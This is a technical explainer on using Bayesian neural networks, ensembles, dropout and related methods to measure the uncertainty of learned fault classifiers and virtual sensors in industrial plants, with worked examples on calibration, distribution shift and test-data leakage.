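# Bayesian neural network uncertainty as a check on overconfident AI monitors in industrial plant

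## What a learned monitor does and how it can be overconfident

A learned monitor is a trained model that reads plant data and reports a condition. Refineries, power stations, steel mills and water works increasingly use neural networks for this. A monitor may identify the fault in a gearbox, estimate a concentration that no instrument measures continuously, or predict how many hours a bearing has left. It makes some of its mistakes with high stated confidence, especially under conditions absent from the training data.

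Engineers have tried to catch these mistakes by attaching an uncertainty to each output. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) gets this uncertainty from a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. A deep ensemble is several networks trained separately on the same task, with their disagreement used as the uncertainty. An uncertainty detector is a rule that flags an output as untrustworthy when its uncertainty passes a threshold. How far to trust the detector depends on where the monitor sits in the plant and what the monitor's confidence figure means.

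### The control loop and the places for a learned model

In a tank of liquid that has to stay at 80 °C, a sensor measures the temperature and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with the target, or set point, and sends a command to an actuator, here the valve that feeds steam to the heater. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes this loop as the basic unit of plant control. Operators watch the process on screens, where they can also change set points and controller settings. Loops can be nested, with one loop determining the set point of another, and their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

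Many hazardous plants also have a separate protection system, the safety instrumented system. It uses sensors, logic, and valves or switches to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Engineers call this a trip. The protection system is often independent of ordinary control so that it keeps working if the control system fails, although NIST notes that some newer designs let the two communicate.

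This independence limits the harm a bad learned monitor can do, but only for hazards that the designers foresaw and set a threshold for. A worn bearing that the monitor wrongly reports as healthy may not cross a trip threshold until late, and a product that slowly drifts off specification may never cross one.

A learned monitor may be a fault classifier, which assigns sensor data to one of a list of conditions, or a remaining-life predictor, which outputs a time to failure. *An Uncertainty-Informed Framework for Trustworthy Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Droguett and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier for bearings that cuts the signal into short segments, turns each into a time-frequency picture and labels it as healthy or as one of three faults. Of the sixteen earlier Bayesian applications to machine health that the paper lists, twelve concern remaining life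 and four concern fault diagnosis. All sixteen assumed that test data would follow the same distribution as training data, which is the assumption most likely to fail in a plant.

A virtual sensor, or soft sensor, infers a hard-to-measure variable from easy-to-measure ones (*KANS*, 2025). Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, give the example of a mineral thickener, a tank in which solids settle out of slurry. The estimated concentration of the underflow governs how well the plant removes water and how safely it can store the waste.

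An adviser, such as a language-model assistant for a nuclear plant, recommends an action to the operator, while a learned controller issues the command itself. Both appear in the literature on digital twins, which are virtual models that are updated with live data from a machine and feed decisions back to it. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways for machine learning to speed up these decisions or generate them outright. Feedback to the machine is still unusual, though. The paper cites an earlier review in which fewer than 10% of digital-twin studies demonstrated any.

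The monitor's position determines how quickly an error leads to an action. A technician usually reads a diagnosis before anyone acts on it, but a wrong virtual-sensor value can reach the controller on the next cycle. Zong and colleagues point out that new sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining may take hours or days, during which the biased estimate can affect control, alarms and production schedules.

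### How scores become confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores z into figures that look like probabilities:

p(class c) = exp(z_c) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

The results are all positive and add up to 1. Suppose a gearbox classifier has the same three labels that *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence for Gear Fault Diagnosis in Motor Drives* (Sahoo, Wang and Blaabjerg, 2024) used in training. The numbers below are invented.

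| Scores | Chipped tooth | Missing tooth | No fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 4, 2, 0 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 6, 3, 0 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

Doubling the scores raises the confidence from 66.5% to 86.7%, even though the measurements and the ranking of the classes are unchanged. The confidence depends only on the gaps between scores, and doubling the gap between two classes squares the odds between them. Training can also widen the gaps without further evidence, because wider gaps keep lowering the training loss even after the network classifies every training example correctly.

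Softmax also cannot return "none of these", because its outputs must add up to 1. Zhou and colleagues observe that a bearing classifier given pure random noise will still return a healthy or faulty condition. When Sahoo and colleagues tested their networks on an eccentric gear, a fault absent from training, two conventional networks gave conflicting answers.

The confidence figure has some value for ranking outputs by how doubtful they are, but rather less as a literal probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) reports that softmax probability corresponds poorly to confidence, yet tends to be lower for wrong answers and for inputs unlike the training data than for right answers.

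### Why confidence can grow far from the data

In a very common type of network, confidence can rise rather than fall as inputs move away from the training data. These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for almost any input to a ReLU classifier, multiplying that input by a large enough number brings the softmax confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 1.

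The proof relies on the network reducing to one linear formula as long as no unit switches on or off. Each score is then a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The switching points divide the input space into a finite number of regions, each with its own formula. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it along a straight line through these regions. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot leave one and later return, and because there are finitely many, it must eventually enter a last region and stay there. From that point each score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the score with the highest rate and every other score grows without limit, and the softmax probability of that class tends to 1. The exception is an exact tie for the highest rate, which a normally trained network is very unlikely to produce. The table above shows the same effect on a small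 scale.

Hein and colleagues then tested this on four trained image classifiers by scaling up random noise until confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor needed was 1.5 for the network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for the other three. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all scores by a constant, does not fix this, because the gap between scores still grows without limit. Refusing low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because the confidence is high. The problem comes from the shape of the function the network computes. By contrast, a radial basis function network, which builds its scores from bumps centred on the training points, gives nearly equal confidence to every class when the input is far from all of those points.

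It is less clear how much of this applies to a plant. The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without bound, and a real transmitter has a limited range. But images have a limited range too, and when the researchers forced the scaled noise back into valid pixel values, the ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the samples. Vibration is a plausible case in a plant, unless the software rescales each segment first, because a machine under heavier load may shake in much the same pattern with a larger amplitude.

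According to *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), a Bayesian treatment with a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to lower the network's confidence on inputs far from the training data. For two-class problems, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) adds that this confidence levels off at some constant below 1, which need not be close to 0.5.

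### Kinds of uncertainty and kinds of change

A monitor is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose a gearbox monitor reports a chipped tooth at 90% confidence 100 times, and technicians open the gearbox each time. If they find a chipped tooth about 90 times, the monitor is calibrated at that confidence level. If they find one only 70 times, it is overconfident, because its stated confidence is higher than the rate at which it is right. A single report isn't enough to establish whether a monitor is calibrated, and a monitor that is well calibrated across a whole fleet can still be badly calibrated on one machine.

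Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. Sahoo and colleagues show that motor torque and voltage signals from a gear with surface wear overlap with those from a sound gear under the same load. More torque recordings would not separate the two, but a different sensor might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more or better data could reduce. A classifier that has learned to identify a root crack from only a few recordings has high epistemic uncertainty, and more recordings are hard to get because producing faults on purpose is risky, even in a laboratory.

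An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is of a type absent from the training data. For example, Zhou and colleagues trained their bearing classifier without data on ball defects, then tested it on ball defects.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs a model receives, while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. When a plant runs a pump at a new speed, the vibration changes, but a reading that indicated a cracked bearing before still indicates one. Conditional shift is a change in that relation. Pumps lose efficiency with wear, and *BALLAST* (2026) cites maintenance guidance that treats this as an expected operating condition rather than a fault. On a worn pump, a virtual flow meter that infers flow from motor speed and pressure will receive familiar readings and report a flow that the pump no longer delivers. Some papers, including *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual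 Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025), call a change in the inputs "data drift" and a change in the relation "concept drift".

The boundary between the two shifts depends on the task. Zhou and colleagues classify sensor faults as covariate shift, which is reasonable when the fault makes the signal look odd. A thermometer that has slowly drifted by three degrees is different, because a reading of 80 °C looks normal but now corresponds to a tank at 83 °C.

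Conditional shift is the worse of the two for an uncertainty detector, because a fixed model computes its uncertainty only from the input. If the worn pump produces the same readings as the new one, the model returns the same estimate with the same uncertainty, and no threshold can separate the two pumps.

### Wrong answer, unfamiliar input, changed plant

When an uncertainty detector raises an alarm, the operator may take it to mean that the classifier's answer is wrong, the input is unfamiliar, or the plant has changed. A monitor can be good at detecting one of these and bad at detecting another. For example, the overlapping torque signals are familiar inputs that are easy to misclassify, and the classifier may still correctly label a cracked bearing at a new speed, which is an unfamiliar input.

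Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label to assign, which is not necessarily related to where the input came from. They tested this on photographs. Pictures that contain several objects are familiar but ambiguous, and uncertainty scores ranked a foreign image as more uncertain than one of these only about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, more than 60% of foreign ones also passed as familiar, averaged over the networks and datasets they tried. A plant's figures will differ from those for image benchmarks, but the argument applies to any classifier trained only on the known classes.

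One response is to use two scores. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) use one score to decide whether an input belongs to the training distribution and, if it does, another to decide whether to trust the label. Each score has its own threshold. They also trained one network design in two ways and found that the version better at spotting foreign images was worse at ranking its own errors on familiar ones. The second score helped clearly when the foreign inputs looked very different from the training data, but little when they looked similar. That is discouraging for plants, where a new fault in a known bearing probably looks far more like the old faults than like noise.

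A monitor's ability to recognize unfamiliar inputs and its ability to catch errors on familiar ones need separate tests. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that methods with better out-of-distribution detection or better calibration did not necessarily catch more errors on familiar inputs, and that none of the advanced scores it compared consistently beat plain softmax confidence.

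Deciding whether the plant has changed requires looking at data over a stretch of time, and usually finding the cause of the change as well. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated data from a cold rolling mill, which thins steel strip between rolls. Switching to a new product changes the rolling parameters, and a change detector can fail to distinguish this from a failing component. Treating every change as a failure causes unnecessary stops, but a model that adapts to every change may learn to treat a real failure as normal. The method leaves the final decision to an operator, who sees how the model's use of each sensor has shifted.

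Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, shows that part of the difficulty of telling a process change from an instrument fault is logical. Suppose a tank's level reading rises by 5 cm and stays there. Either the liquid rose or the gauge acquired an offset. The readings, including their noise, have the same distribution in both cases, so no test on that channel alone can tell them apart better than chance. Knowledge of the plant helps a little, because a jump faster than the pumps could cause must come from the gauge, but a slow drift can't be identified this way.

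In tests on a simulated tank and a simulated heated vessel, Klymenko's method detected 207 sensor drifts from a single channel but correctly attributed only 2 of them to the instrument. It attributed 176 to a change in the process, which would have sent operators to look for an event that never happened. With a second channel that measured the rate of change independently, the method was correct in 198 of 213 cases. A better network reading only the first channel could not have matched that result, because the information it needed came from the second instrument.

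## How to compute the uncertainty

Training normally leaves a network with one set of weights, but many other sets would fit the training data about as well. On an input that the data barely covered, these sets can give quite different outputs. Bayesian neural networks, deep ensembles and less compute-intensive variants run several plausible networks on the same input, or approximate doing so, and use the spread of the outputs to measure the monitor's uncertainty from limited training data. How a method finds its plausible networks determines how much computation it needs and how reliable that measure is.

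### Bayes' rule and the averaged prediction

Let w stand for all the weights of a network and D for the training data. A Bayesian treatment starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over weights that the engineer chooses before seeing any data, usually a Gaussian centred on zero. Bayes' rule then updates it:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D)

The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the labels in the training data. The posterior p(w | D) is high for weights that fit the data and are probable under the prior. The denominator p(D) is the likelihood averaged over the prior.

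To predict the label y of a new input x, the monitor averages the outputs of all possible networks, weighting each by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The integral has as many dimensions as the network has weights, so nobody can solve it exactly for a network of useful size. Instead, the software draws n sets of weights from the posterior, or from an approximation of it, and averages the n outputs.

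Markov chain Monte Carlo produces these draws by moving through the space of weights so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that it is more faithful to the posterior than variational inference, but requires a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings. They add that comparisons with the most careful runs, which serve as a reference, confirm that approximations requiring less computation often differ substantially from the true posterior. Nearly every method an engineer could run in a plant is one of these approximations.

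### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w) and adjusts q to match the posterior as closely as possible. The usual choice, the mean-field approximation, treats the weights as independent and gives each one its own Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

The measure of mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p), the average under q of log q(w) − log p(w). It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The mismatch with the posterior is impossible to compute directly, because it contains p(D), but a rearrangement avoids the problem:

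log p(D) = ELBO + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w | D))

ELBO = average under q of log p(D | w) − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

Since log p(D) does not depend on q, any change to q that raises the evidence lower bound (ELBO) lowers the mismatch by the same amount. The first term of the ELBO increases when q puts more probability on weights that fit the data, and the second lowers the ELBO as q moves away from the prior.

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, showed how to do this with ordinary training software. Each training step runs as follows:

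1. Draw a standard Gaussian random number ε for every weight.
2. Set each weight to μ + σε.
3. Run a batch of training examples through the network with these weights and estimate the ELBO.
4. Compute the gradient with respect to every μ and σ, and adjust both.

After training, the monitor draws a new set of weights for each pass and collects the outputs. The method stores two numbers per weight, so it doubles the parameters.

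Its training signal is noisy. If all the examples in a batch share one draw of ε, their errors are correlated, and past a certain point a larger batch no longer averages the noise away. A separate draw for every example would fix this but takes too much memory and computation, as a network has far more weights than units. Flipout, a trick from Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Flipout*, makes one draw ΔW per layer and batch and gives each example n its own pattern of flipped signs:

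ΔW_n = ΔW ∘ (r_n s_nᵀ)

Here r_n and s_n are random vectors of +1s and −1s, and ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. Independent Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero, so flipping signs leaves its distribution unchanged and the gradient stays unbiased. In every network that Wen and colleagues tried, the variance of the gradient fell almost in inverse proportion to the batch size, as if each example had its own draw. Flipout needs a second matrix multiplication, so each update takes about twice as much computation. Zhou and colleagues used Flipout in both the convolutional and the output layers of their bearing classifier.

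The independence assumption also makes mean-field inference underestimate uncertainty. Suppose the data determine the sum of two weights well but not the two weights separately. Each weight can then vary widely as long as the other compensates, so the posterior is a narrow diagonal ridge. A mean-field Gaussian cannot lie along a diagonal, so it shrinks until it fits inside the ridge. If the correlation between the two weights is −0.99, the Gaussian's standard deviation for each weight is about 14% of the true value. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, give this as the known reason for the underestimate.

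### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off random units on each training pass so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The monitor runs the same input many times, with different units switched off each time, and uses the spread of the outputs to measure uncertainty.

*Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015) justifies this in Bayesian terms as variational inference with an unusual q. Instead of using a Gaussian, q decides by a coin flip whether each unit's weights keep their trained values or become zero, so drawing from q is the same as applying dropout.

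Dropout adds no parameters and hardly any training time, and many networks already contain the necessary layers. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical safety methods, estimates that the repeated sampling multiplies computation by 20 to 100 when the network is in use. A graphics processor can run the sampling passes in parallel and answer about as fast as before, but *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that constrained hardware may have to run them one after another.

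### Deep ensembles

To build a deep ensemble, the engineer trains K networks with the same architecture on the same data and changes only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. The monitor averages their outputs. This requires no special software, and the networks can train in parallel.

Networks trained from different starting points tend to compute different functions, whereas dropout and mean-field inference explore the area around a single solution. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore rate ensembles as the standard to beat, but training, memory and computation all grow in proportion to K, the number of networks. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) used four networks in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* and cite earlier work that found diminishing returns beyond five.

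### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights finds the peak w* of the posterior. At a peak the slope is zero, so the log posterior nearby looks like an upside-down bowl:

log p(w | D) ≈ log p(w* | D) − ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior, and it measures how sharply that function curves in each direction at w*. The approximation is a Gaussian with mean w* and covariance H⁻¹. The data constrain the weights tightly in directions where the curvature is strong, but the weights could be quite different in directions where it is weak without harming the fit. The approximation covers only one peak of the posterior.

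*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) says the method takes relatively little computation and credits David MacKay with the first extensive study of it, in 1992. The difficulty is the size of H, which for a million weights has a trillion entries and takes up about 4 terabytes at four bytes per entry. One remedy is to keep only the diagonal, which again ignores correlations between weights. Another is to approximate each layer's block of H by a product of two much smaller matrices, one sized by the layer's number of inputs and the other by its number of outputs. Computing the eigenvectors of these matrices takes time that grows with the cube of the layer's width, according to *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021), but the computer does this only once, up front.

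The remedy that needs the least computation is to treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain. *Laplace Redux* (2021) provides a ready-made software package for this. If the last layer of a bearing classifier connects 128 features to four conditions, it has 512 weights, and their full covariance matrix has 262,144 entries, which take up about one megabyte. The rest of the network runs once per input, and only the last layer needs sampling. This assumes that the earlier layers extract the right features, so the computed uncertainty excludes any uncertainty about those features.

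### From several outputs to one figure

All of these methods end with a handful of outputs for the same input. For a classifier, the usual summary is entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes are equally likely:

H(p) = −Σ p_c ln p_c

The natural logarithm gives entropy in units called nats, and two equally likely classes have ln 2 = 0.693 nats. With K networks whose outputs are p_1 to p_K and whose average output is p̄, there are three quantities to compute:

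- Predictive entropy, H(p̄), measures total uncertainty.
- Expected entropy, the average of H(p_1) to H(p_K), estimates the aleatoric part.
- Mutual information, the predictive entropy minus the expected entropy, estimates the epistemic part. It is zero when all the networks give the same output.

Suppose four networks judge whether a bearing is cracked or sound. The probabilities are invented.

| Probability of a crack from the four networks | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
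|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 99%, 99%, 99%, 99% | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

An output of 50% from all four networks indicates that the signal is ambiguous, as when worn and sound gears produce overlapping torque signals. If two networks output 99% and two output 1%, their predictions are confident but contradictory, which means the training data did not determine how to classify this kind of input. The average is 50% in both cases, so the predictive entropy is also the same, and an alarm based on predictive entropy alone cannot distinguish them.

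If all four networks give a 99% probability of a fault but the bearing is sound, predictive entropy and mutual information are both close to zero, so no sensible threshold flags the output. The same thing happens whenever the plausible networks share a mistake, for example because they all learned from the same mislabelled recordings.

A virtual sensor or remaining-life predictor outputs a number, so variance takes the place of entropy. Each network k predicts a mean μ_k and a variance σ_k² for the noise. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, split the total like this:

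total variance = average of the σ_k² + variance of the μ_k

The average predicted variance is the aleatoric part and the variance of the means is the epistemic part. Suppose four networks estimate the solids content of a thickener's underflow at 60, 62, 58 and 60%, each with a standard deviation of 3 points. The aleatoric part is 9 and the epistemic part is 2, so the total variance is 11 and the total standard deviation is 3.3 points. If the estimates are 50, 70, 55 and 65% instead, the average is still 60%, but the epistemic part rises to 62.5 and the total standard deviation to 8.5 points.

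Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the type of model and its inputs. The aleatoric figure is also a network output, so it can be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. Blørstad and colleagues removed the extreme values of two inputs from a housing dataset before training and put them in the test set. The average noise variance that a single network predicted rose from 0.011 to 0.044, although the noise in the data had not necessarily changed. A single network has no epistemic term, so the unfamiliarity could only appear as predicted noise.

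### Whether dropout and ensembles count as Bayesian

Le Folgoc and colleagues accept that Monte Carlo dropout is formally variational inference, but argue that its approximate posterior fits the true one so poorly that the result is essentially non-Bayesian. They fitted a model with ten weights, of which dropout can represent only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. None of these was the model that had generated the data, so dropout gave that model a probability of zero. Any finite ensemble would fail this test too, so on its own it is weak evidence against dropout.

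Their more serious complaint is that the positions of those versions have little to do with how uncertain the weights are. For example, in a model with one weight w and one input x, if dropout removes the weight with probability d, the output is either wx or 0, and its variance is d(1 − d)(wx)². This variance doesn't depend on the number of training examples, but epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate. The user sets d by hand, usually to whatever value gives the best accuracy. In a deep network, training can affect the spread indirectly through the learned weights, but nothing forces the spread to match the posterior.

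Simple tests support the complaint. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted curves with known noise and found that the dropout spread stayed nearly constant where a properly sampled Bayesian network became less certain. They do not reject the method, but they advise against treating its output as epistemic uncertainty without testing it first. This matters in practice for machine health, because all four of the earlier fault-diagnosis applications that Zhou and colleagues list used dropout. Zhou and colleagues chose Flipout because of the dispute over dropout's validity.

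Deep ensembles have no prior and no posterior in their recipe. Their supporters sometimes describe the members as good samples from the posterior, since each lands in a different region that fits the data well. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer a frequentist reading instead. A frequentist asks how much the trained network would change if someone collected the training data again. The bootstrap estimates this by giving the existing examples random weights, retraining, and repeating the process many times. Jain and Bates prove that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, the mutual information among bootstrapped networks approaches the Bayesian value. For n training examples that value is approximately

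(1 / 2n) × Σ σ_c² / p_c

where p_c is the true probability of class c and σ_c²/n is the variance of the network's estimate of it. It falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data.

The bootstrap figure can be split into a part that comes from reweighting the data and a part that comes from the random seed. A deep ensemble varies only the seed. Across four datasets (two of everyday photographs, one of skin lesions and one of news articles), the data part was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the seed part. Ordinary deep ensembles reproduced the seed part well, with estimates 83 to 94% as large and rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. So ensembles appear to capture most of what the bootstrap measures, with a small fraction of the computation.

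The weak point is the proof's assumption that a single best set of weights exists and that training finds it. The seed would then make no difference, but in the experiments it made most of the difference. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the assumptions are doubtful for deep networks and that the proof has little bearing on small datasets, which are what most plants have for faults. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) likewise describes an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty as disagreement caused by random initialization. High disagreement in a plant monitor is therefore good evidence that training did not determine the answer, and somewhat weaker evidence that more recordings would determine it.

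### Cheaper ensembles

Several designs try to get the disagreement of an ensemble without storing K full networks. The one with the most relevant tests is BatchEnsemble, which keeps one shared weight matrix W per layer and gives each member k two short vectors:

W_k = W ∘ (r_k s_kᵀ)

BatchEnsemble uses the same product as Flipout, but its vectors are learned in training instead of drawn as random signs. For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, ten separate networks need 100,000 weights, while BatchEnsemble needs 12,000. All the ensemble members can run in a single pass.

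Two papers from 2026 report conflicting results on whether BatchEnsemble works. Blørstad and colleagues tested ensembles of ten on five tabular datasets and two time series (monthly electricity production and daily minimum temperature). BatchEnsemble's uncertainty estimates were as good as those of deep ensembles and clearly better than those of dropout. On the time series, BatchEnsemble needed 10,790 parameters, while the deep ensemble needed 55,380. Zamyatin and colleagues tested ensembles of four on photographs and found that BatchEnsemble behaved like a single network. When networks trained on pictures of animals and vehicles were shown pictures of house numbers, the average mutual information was 0.277 for the deep ensemble, 0.122 for dropout and 0.010 for BatchEnsemble.

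Their training costs for one image classifier on one graphics processor were as follows.

| Method | Parameters (millions) | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 11.17 | 15 min |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 11.17 | 18 min |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | 11.22 | 61 min |
| Deep ensemble, four networks | 44.71 | 75 min |

BatchEnsemble saved memory but little training time, because every member has to see every example.

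Blørstad and colleagues suspect that image networks leave the members little room to differ because they reuse the same small filters across the whole picture. They concede that this does not explain why Zamyatin and colleagues found near-identical members in a plain network without such filters. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the better results in the original BatchEnsemble paper mostly to larger networks and longer training. Even where BatchEnsemble did well, its epistemic variance was on a different scale from the deep ensemble's, so a threshold set for one would be useless for the other. On the altered housing data, the two made errors of about the same size, but BatchEnsemble's variance rose to 0.073 and the deep ensemble's to 0.386.

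In a plant, a virtual sensor that reads temperatures and flows resembles the tests on tables and time series, while a bearing classifier that reads time-frequency images resembles the image tests.

### A diffusion sampler for industrial models

Ma, Le Ny and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsically Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification in Industrial Data-Driven Models via Diffusion Sampler*, try to sample from the posterior more faithfully without the long chains of Markov chain Monte Carlo. They train a second network, the drift network, to generate weights for the virtual sensor. Each draw starts with all the weights at zero. At every step the computer adds a little random noise and an adjustment from the drift network, and the weights at the end of the run are one sample.

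Without the drift network, the noise would produce a plain Gaussian. Training penalizes the total size of the drift the network adds and rewards ending at weights with high posterior probability. At the optimum, the end points follow the posterior. The hard-to-compute p(D) drops out because it is the same for all weights. Each draw of weights takes 100 small steps, and the virtual sensor then makes one pass per draw, as it would for each member of an ensemble.

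The main test used data from a full-scale ammonia plant. The virtual sensor used 26 continuous measurements to estimate residual carbon monoxide, which poisons the catalyst and which the plant measures only offline. Ma and colleagues trained on the first 80% of the record and tested on the rest. They compared the share of true values that fell inside the predicted intervals (the interval coverage) with the share that should have. The table gives the average gap over five runs, in percentage points, without any later correction.

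| Method | 4 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Single network with predicted noise | 3.21 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 7.58 | 10.90 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 9.10 | 9.05 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.10 | 2.29 |
| Diffusion sampler | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Dropout and mean-field inference did worse than a single network that predicted only its own noise, and more dropout passes made the gap wider. An ensemble of 128 was no better than one of four. Stein variational gradient descent, another sampling method, had an even smaller gap of 0.63 with four samples, but its squared error was 16% higher than the diffusion sampler's.

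The ranking changed in a simulated penicillin fermentation, where a linear model is enough and mean-field inference came a close second to the diffusion sampler. The ammonia network was small, with one hidden layer of 32 units. Because the drift network has to output a drift value for every weight of the virtual sensor, it is unclear whether the approach would scale to a large vibration classifier. Ma and colleagues also did not deliberately change the operating conditions. They obtained good intervals on the later part of one plant's record, which is a milder test than a new feedstock or a failing sensor.

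### What suits plant hardware

A true deep ensemble is the natural first choice for a virtual sensor that uses a small network, because most industrial computers can easily hold it. At four bytes per parameter, one of the time-series networks of Blørstad and colleagues takes up about 22 kilobytes, and ten take 222. BatchEnsemble's memory savings matter more for a model like the image classifier of Zamyatin and colleagues, where four networks take 179 megabytes instead of 45, but its members failed to disagree there. BatchEnsemble makes most sense on a microcontroller that reads a few process variables and has very little memory, provided that someone first checks that the members' outputs differ.

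Response time depends on the number of passes and on whether the hardware can run them in parallel. If one pass takes 2 milliseconds and the passes run one after another, a four-network ensemble takes 8 milliseconds and 50 dropout passes take 100. Either would be fast enough for a thickener, but the dropout passes would be too slow for a control loop that repeats every 20 milliseconds. Any of these methods would work for a remaining-life predictor that reports once an hour.

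The last-layer Laplace approximation has a clear advantage for a large network that the plant has already approved, because it leaves the trained weights unchanged, adds about a megabyte, and needs only one pass through the bulk of the network. However, it requires the training data, which a vendor may not supply. Dropout also takes little work to apply to an existing network that has dropout layers, but the ammonia results are a reason to check dropout's intervals before relying on them.

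Variational inference with Flipout suits a team that trains its own large classifier and cannot store several copies. It stores two numbers per weight however many samples the monitor draws, though each sample still requires a full pass through the network. The diffusion sampler does most of its computation offline, and an engineer can store four draws and run them like an ensemble of four. It is probably best used for a small virtual sensor whose true values come from slow laboratory analysis, because that is where the plant has the fewest measurements to spare for correcting the intervals afterwards.

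## Testing calibration and choosing an alarm threshold

An entropy of 0.3 may be routine for one bearing classifier and very unusual for another. Before a detector goes into service, engineers need to run it on data not used in training, compare its probabilities with what happened, and choose the uncertainty above which it raises a flag. The results depend heavily on how they choose which data to set aside.

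### Separating the test data

The full procedure divides the data into four parts. The network learns its weights from the training set. Engineers compare designs on a validation set, use a calibration set to adjust the probabilities and choose the alarm threshold, and run the finished detector once on a test set. When data is scarce, they often merge the validation and calibration sets. Any scaling constants, such as the mean of a signal, should come from the training set alone.

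Vibration data is easy to split incorrectly between training and test sets. A ten-second recording can yield hundreds of short windows, which are far more similar to each other than to windows from another machine. If software assigns these windows to the two sets at random, the network can score well by recognizing the recording instead of the fault. This is a form of data leakage, a link between inputs and answers that exists in the dataset but not in service.

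In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on three public bearing datasets. They kept each trained network fixed and changed only the test set, so weaker training could not explain the difference. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over fault types, for networks that read the raw vibration signal. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen signal with the fault scores higher than a randomly chosen signal without it, so 50% is chance.

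| Dataset | New bearings | Training bearings, other conditions | Later part of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western Reserve | 63.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Paderborn | 54.3% | 86.9% | 98.6% |
| Ottawa | 87.3% | 90.2% | 99.9% |

The middle column matters because many researchers consider a change of load or speed a fair test. On the Case Western data, a network trained on a single recording per fault type classified faults perfectly on the same bearings at other loads but did little better than chance on different bearings. The effect was smaller on the Ottawa data, partly because only some of the signals in that test set came from training bearings.

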